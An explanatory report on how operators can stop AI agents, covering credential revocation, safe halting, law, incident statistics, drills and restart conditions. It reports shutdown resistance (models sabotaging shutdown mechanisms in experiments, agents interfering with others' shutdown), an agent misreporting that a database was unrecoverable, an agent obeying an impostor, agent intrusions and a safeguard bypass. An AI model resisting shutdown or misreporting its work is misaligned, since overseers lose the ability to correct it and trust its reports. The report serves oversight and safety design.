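An operator can stop an agent without its cooperation. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) explains that a language model only produces output, such as a request to send an email. A separate program holds the email account and sends the email. That program is conventional software, so closing the account or cutting the connection will stop the emails whatever the model writes, whereas telling the model to stop may not.

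Stopping an agent is difficult because different organisations often control different parts of the system. The company using an agent can close its accounts, a cloud provider can switch off its servers, and the developer can cut off access to the model. Perez points out that none of them can stop the whole system.

### The order of work

The operator should usually revoke the agent's access first, then halt its processes, bring connected systems to a safe condition, and check what the agent did. Revoking access comes first because it also works against copies of the agent that nobody has found.

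To revoke an agent's access, the operator needs to know what access it has. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) addressed this in interim advice in August 2026, and intends to follow it with more formal guidance. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC wants each agent to have its own identity and only the credentials its task requires. The NCSC wants organisations to include in an agent's potential "blast radius" the keys it uses to call other software, the permissions users have granted it to act through their accounts, the keys it uses to log in to remote machines, and any sessions already open. Organisations should also name someone responsible for the agent's operation, log what it does, and be able to halt it immediately.

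The NCSC also recommends short-lived credentials where possible. These matter because some services check when a credential expires but not whether somebody has revoked it. Suppose a credential lasts an hour and the operator halts the agent five minutes after it is issued. A surviving copy of the agent that acts every two seconds could take 1,650 more actions before the credential expires. With a five-minute credential, the copy could take at most 150 more actions, whenever the operator halted the agent.

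Revoking all of an agent's permissions at once is dangerous if the agent controls something that has to keep running. A chemical process may keep heat and pressure under control only while it runs, so stopping it abruptly can cause the release that the stop was meant to prevent. The operator of the plant robot could immediately revoke its permission to open vents, but should switch the cooling pump to a backup controller before revoking the robot's access to it.

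When halting processes, the operator should first stop whatever starts or restarts the agents. Otherwise new agents may appear as fast as the old ones stop.

Once an agent stops, the systems connected to it need to stay safe without it. Perez describes how a stopped train destroyed the centre of Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in July 2013. An engineer had parked the train, which was carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil, on a slope above the town for the night, using both hand brakes and air brakes to hold it. When the lead locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut off its fuel and switched off its electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. That left no locomotive running to supply the air brakes. The air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and the derailment, fire and explosions killed 47 people. A robot that holds a valve shut with its own arm presents the same danger,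 because the valve may open when the battery runs down.

The final check should rely on records the agent could not change. The vent controller's log shows which orders the controller received, whatever the robot's own log contains. An agent's account of the damage is only a starting point, since it can be wrong: Replit's coding agent reported that a deleted database could not be recovered when it could. Investigators also need to copy the agent's memory and logs before anyone cleans up, because deleting a misbehaving agent may delete the best evidence of what it did.

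### Four questions about any stop

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, argues that the phrase "kill switch" makes stopping sound like a purely technical problem, when it is also a matter of who holds which powers. He asks four questions about any arrangement for stopping a machine: what can people interrupt, who may do it, on what evidence, and whose knowledge counts? He compares the answers in four cases:

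| | What people can interrupt | Who may do it | On what evidence | Whose knowledge counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalator | The whole machine, at once and usually safely | Anyone present | A hazard they can see | Anyone's |
| Process plant | The process, in stages | Qualified operators, regulators and courts | Readings past limits set in advance | Certified experts and officials |
| Railway | One train, with effects on the trains around it | Passengers can raise an alarm; drivers and controllers can act on it | Signals laid down in rulebooks | Passengers' and staff's |
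| Distributed agent | Parts of the system, while others may keep running | Developer, user company and infrastructure provider, each for its own part | Mostly the company's own judgment, on evidence the agent may corrupt | Divided among developer, user company and users |

A stop control is of little use if the people beside it don't think of using it. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign to remind riders about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman that July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes, though one rescue does not prove that the campaign worked.

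In a process plant, the person who notices a danger often isn't authorized to act on it. California's rules for oil refineries address this by making every employee what this report calls an adviser. Any employee can recommend a shutdown over a safety hazard, and the qualified operator in charge can order one.

A stop control should also confirm to the person using it that the signal got through, as an incident on the London Underground illustrates. On current Underground trains, pulling the passenger alarm between stations does not apply the brakes but alerts the driver, who can continue to the next platform, where people can leave safely. In 2013, smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station and passengers pulled the alarm. Seeing little or no response, about 13 of them, including children, climbed out onto the track. The alarm had worked as designed, but nobody had told them. An operator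 who presses stop and sees no change on the screen may similarly try something more drastic, such as cutting power to the whole plant.

With distributed agents, the party that detects the danger may not know whose agent it is. In July 2026, the AI platform Hugging Face detected and stopped an intrusion into its systems without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. Until a victim knows who owns an agent, it can shut the agent out of its own systems but cannot ask the owner to revoke the agent's keys or halt its copies. Giving each agent its own identity, as the NCSC advises, could help victims find the owner sooner, at least when the agent is not using a stolen identity.

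### Agents that resist, and agents that obey too readily

An agent may be able to interfere with its own stop mechanism. Perez cites an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues with 13 models and more than 100,000 trials. To finish an assigned task, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Most became more likely to resist when the researchers put that instruction in the system prompt, which is supposed to take priority over the user's instructions. In September 2026, researchers reported that agents can also interfere with another agent's shutdown, so no agent should be responsible for passing a stop order to the others.

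These experiments show that resistance is possible, but not that it is common, because the situations are artificial and the models often suspect a test. In a benchmark built from realistic and harmless tasks, the rate of shutdown resistance was about 16%, among the lowest for the kinds of misbehaviour measured. Perez found just two cases of a system resisting interruption among 1,213 recorded incidents, though the incidents go back to 2003 and few involved agents.

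In the opposite failure, one agent shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrative privileges on the orders of a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. Authenticating orders prevents this. Both failures are reasons to put the stop in software or hardware that the agent cannot alter, so that stopping does not depend on the agent's judgment.

### How often anything stops a harmful system

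To find out what happens in practice, Perez studied the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. He took the 1,480 incidents recorded by May 2026, set aside 80 to develop his method, and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify the other 1,400 independently. He fixed the categories in advance and settled disagreements by rules he had set before applying them to the whole collection. After he removed cases in which AI was incidental to the harm, 1,213 remained.

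In 972 of these, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system. The other 241 stopped in these ways:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a company withdrawing its product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency or executive | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 |

The technical cut-off, which most people picture when they hear "kill switch", was the least common. Perez also asked what could have stopped the 972 systems that kept running. In 340 cases, somebody could have used an existing stop but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but missing. By his count, the technology existed in 506 of those but nobody had the legal or institutional power to use it, and in the other 126 the technology itself was missing.

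The missing element was a legal one in 87% of the cases involving systems that do not act by themselves, but in only 5 of the 35 involving autonomous agents. The other 30 lacked the technical means to stop. Most of those were vehicles and robots, and only six were software agents. Even so, 32% of autonomous agents were stopped, compared with 18% of systems that do not act by themselves. Perez does not know whether this is because institutions are warier of autonomous machines or because the machines are more dangerous.

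For the 80% figure, Perez does not count a withdrawal after the harm is complete as a stop. A security robot that bumped into a small child therefore appears as a case with no stop, although the shopping centre took its robots off patrol within days. Many harms of this kind are over in a second, and no operator could have interrupted them. The figure also cannot be used to estimate how often stops fail in general, because the database collects things that went wrong, and a stop that prevented harm is less likely to appear in it.

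The explanation of what was missing is less certain than the count of stops. The two models gave the same answer about what stopped the system in 80% of cases, but about whether a stop had been feasible in only 60%. Adjusted for chance, agreement on feasibility was 0.32, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. Perez re-examined 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed, and he changed the classification of five. He also applied a rule that deepfakes and similar content count as legal gaps, which accounts for much of the legal total. Treating them as a technical problem, because no filter reliably catches them, would change the result. The finding that agents mostly lack technical means does not depend much on that rule, but it is based on only 35 cases.

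### What the law requires

Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping. None fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when operation may resume.

The European Union's AI Act is among the more specific laws on stopping AI systems. Article 14 requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar procedure, and the Act also obliges organisations that use such a system to suspend it when they have reason to think it presents a risk. However, Perez finds that the Act does not specify who may order a suspension, what evidence they need, or under what conditions the system may restart. A provider could therefore comply by supplying a working stop button, even if no employee feels entitled to press it.

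The United States has no federal law of this kind. The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill that two members of Congress from opposing parties introduced on 23 July 2026, would create one. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that developers would have to maintain several ways to intervene, such as refusing new requests, restricting users, reducing computing power, disabling one capability or shutting the whole model down. The government would not control a shutdown button, but after a serious incident the Secretary of Homeland Security could order measures proportionate to the danger. The developer would have to act as soon as practicable, preserve the model and its operating records, and confirm that it had complied. Officials could check compliance through audits and inspections.

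The bill covers more of Perez's questions than the European Act does. It identifies who may give the order and lists the grounds, which include sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding actions from monitoring, and unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage.

The bill's reach is narrow, though. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it would apply only to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing, so an agent that escaped from a developer's own test might not count. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, which is far too long if officials have to order an emergency stop. Defying an emergency order could bring a penalty of $20 million a day.

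On 26 November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Its Democratic sponsor, Ted Lieu, wants it passed before the current Congress ends. Otherwise its supporters will have to introduce it again.

California is also still at the proposal stage. On 18 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on AI safety, but it does not immediately require anyone to install a kill switch, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. The order gave state officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to state law. The subjects include an emergency shutoff, independent checks of companies' safety plans, and wider reporting of incidents in which developers lose control of a system. Newsom announced experts for the work in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading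 experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that some of these ideas, including the kill switch, were in a bill Newsom vetoed in 2024. The recommendations could form the basis of a special legislative session.

### Whether a switch distracts from permissions

Critics of kill switches argue that they focus attention on the last moments of a failure rather than its cause, which is often that the agent had more access than it needed. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project, which publishes a standard list of software risks, ranks "excessive agency" among the leading risks of applications built on language models. It recommends granting only the permissions a task requires and having a person approve consequential actions. A company that advertises its kill switch may feel less pressure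 to take these precautions.

The criticism is right to put narrow permissions ahead of a stop switch. Permissions work even when nobody is watching, whereas a switch depends on someone noticing the danger, deciding to act and being quick enough. The test of Claude Code's permission requests showed that people miss most dangerous actions even when a screen asks them to approve each one.

The reply is that some permissions are both necessary and dangerous. A robot that can close valves can close the wrong one, and any restriction that removed that danger would make the robot useless. Perez also points out that none of the project's remedies halts a system that is already running. Supporters of the American bill make a related argument. In a statement published by the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, the head of the Alliance for Secure AI says that no law ensures that the companies building the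 most powerful models can shut them down.

Narrow permissions also make the switch more reliable. If each credential independently has a 99% chance of being successfully revoked, an agent with three credentials would lose all its access 97% of the time, but one with 30 would do so only 74% of the time. An organisation needs the same list of permissions to stop an agent as it does to limit one, so it should not rely on the switch if it cannot write that list.

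### Stand-down drills

The only way to find out whether a stop works is to try it. In a stand-down drill, an organisation orders its agents to stop, then checks that they have stopped and can no longer reach any systems. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* argues that agents should get no access to systems until their owner is sure they will obey such an order. It also argues for testing agents as a team, since testing them one at a time can miss what they do together. For example, stopping each agent alone would not reveal that one restarts another.

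A drill should produce three measurements. Here are invented results for a team of six agents at the plant:

| Measure | How to take it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to halt | From the order to the last action by any agent | 40 seconds |
| Actions after the order | Count what the connected systems received | 9, of which 2 changed a setting |
| Surviving access | Try every key and session after the halt | 1 of 14 still worked |

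The time to halt should be measured by the slowest agent, since an average would hide one that kept working for ten minutes. The acceptable time depends on the task. Forty seconds would be fine for an agent that drafts maintenance reports, but far too long for one that can vent a tank.

An agent that spends ten seconds closing a half-open valve after a stop order may be following its shutdown procedure, so not every action after the order is a fault. Testers should decide before the test which actions they will allow, or they may be tempted to excuse whatever they see.

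Access that still works after a stop is the easiest failure to miss, because it causes no visible activity. All six agents may be silent while a copy of one, or an intruder, could still use an open session. The testers should try each key themselves rather than ask the agents whether they have lost access.

The drill also tests people. If the engineer who built the stop always runs the drill on a quiet afternoon, the organisation will learn little about what a new operator would do at 4 am, with one colleague asleep and another holding the only security token. In its earlier guidance, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the NCSC asks teams to decide before deploying an agent who can stop it, and a drill shows whether they can reach that person.

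In hostile conditions, the stop mechanism is also a target. In 2017, investigators found malware, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. Attackers had designed it to reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state, and investigators found it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. Drills should therefore check that the stop controllers still run the software version the engineers installed. Some drills should also begin with a fault already in place, such as a jammed link or a disabled controller.

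### What 300 successful drills prove

A long run of successful drills supports a weaker conclusion than most people expect. If a stop fails with probability *p* each time, and the drills are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

A run of 300 successful drills, like the 300 correct valve closures discussed earlier, gives 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. If the rate were 1%, the chance of 300 successes would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, just under the 5% that 95% confidence allows. If the rate were 0.9%, the chance would be almost 7%.

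A handy approximation is that *n* successes without a failure put the upper limit at about 3/*n*:

| Drills, all successful | Upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |

A single failure in 300 drills raises the limit to about 1.6%. The organisation would then need more than 470 drills in total, with no further failures, to bring it back below 1%. If it fixes the fault, it cannot simply keep counting the earlier successes, because they came from a different system. Some may still be relevant, but the organisation would have to judge that rather than calculate it.

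At one drill a month, 300 drills take 25 years. Testers can run thousands overnight on a simulated copy of the system, which is a good way to find software faults. But those runs use the same software and assumptions, so a mistake in the simulation affects all of them.

Organisations should be careful when pooling drill results from different conditions. If an organisation spreads 300 drills evenly over ten conditions, such as a lost link or a missing operator, each condition has only 30. The overall failure rate may be below 1% while the rate with a lost link is as high as 10%, and the operator may need the stop most when the link is lost.

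These limits are a reason to have several independent ways to stop an agent. If two methods each fail 1% of the time for unrelated reasons, both will fail together only about once in 10,000 attempts. No organisation could confirm that rate by drilling the two together, because it would need about 30,000 successful drills. It has to drill each method separately and look hard for anything they share, such as a power supply or an administrator's password.

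### Conditions for resuming

Once an agent has stopped, there is often pressure to restart it quickly because work piles up, customers complain, and the cause may look obvious. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil disaster, the US government suspended deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico for a planned six months. Perez notes that rigs left the Gulf and that two drilling companies later went bankrupt, so the costs of a stop can continue after it ends. An organisation that decides in advance what it needs before restarting can avoid both a rushed return and an indefinite suspension.

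Aviation has a well-developed procedure for grounding aircraft and returning them to service. In March 2019, after two fatal crashes, the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before anyone had established the cause, and set no date for its return. The regulator lifted the ban in November 2020, after specifying the corrections required before each aircraft could fly again, including changes to the flight-control software. The return required evidence that the danger had gone, but not a completed accident investigation.

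The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, shows how a stop works without such a procedure. Anthropic released the model to the public on 9 June 2026, with filters that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. It also offered a small group of organisations Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both models, including that of Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

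The government cited a demonstrated way around the safeguards but disclosed no specific finding about national security. Anthropic objected that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts. The department used an export-control power, and the order is unpublished, so outsiders cannot check what evidence it required.

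Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocked the demonstrated method. Access returned in stages, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the withdrawal. It was sensible to restore access gradually and to tie the return to a specific repair. But blocking one known method is weak evidence that the filter would block methods nobody has demonstrated yet, and without published conditions for the return, it is hard to judge whether 19 days was too long or too short. The case also shows the value of preparing partial stops, because Anthropic would not have had to withdraw the models from its American users if it had been able to restrict access by nationality.

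For an agent, the person responsible for restarting it should be able to confirm the following:

- The team knows what caused the failure, or has imposed a limit that makes a repeat harmless whatever the cause.
- The repair passes a test that reproduces the original failure, and variations on it that the repairers did not see.
- Somebody has accounted for every queued instruction, copy and credential, and the agent will start with new keys.
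- The stop has worked in a drill since the repair.
- Everyone knows what would trigger another stop.

The person who gives this approval should not be someone who made the repair or who loses money while the agent is idle. If the cause is still unknown, the limit must be one the agent can't change. The plant's managers might not know why the robot tried to vent a tank, but they could still let it read gauges if they physically disconnect it from the vents.

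A staged return limits the damage from a bad repair, but each stage has to be long enough to reveal one. Suppose the repaired robot would still make the same mistake in one task out of 1,000. A trial of 100 tasks would have a 90% chance of showing nothing wrong. It would take about 3,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once. The robot can do that many while reading gauges or closing valves in a training area, where a mistake does little harm. It cannot do that many trials of venting tanks, so permission to vent should return last, and only with an operator's approval for each use.
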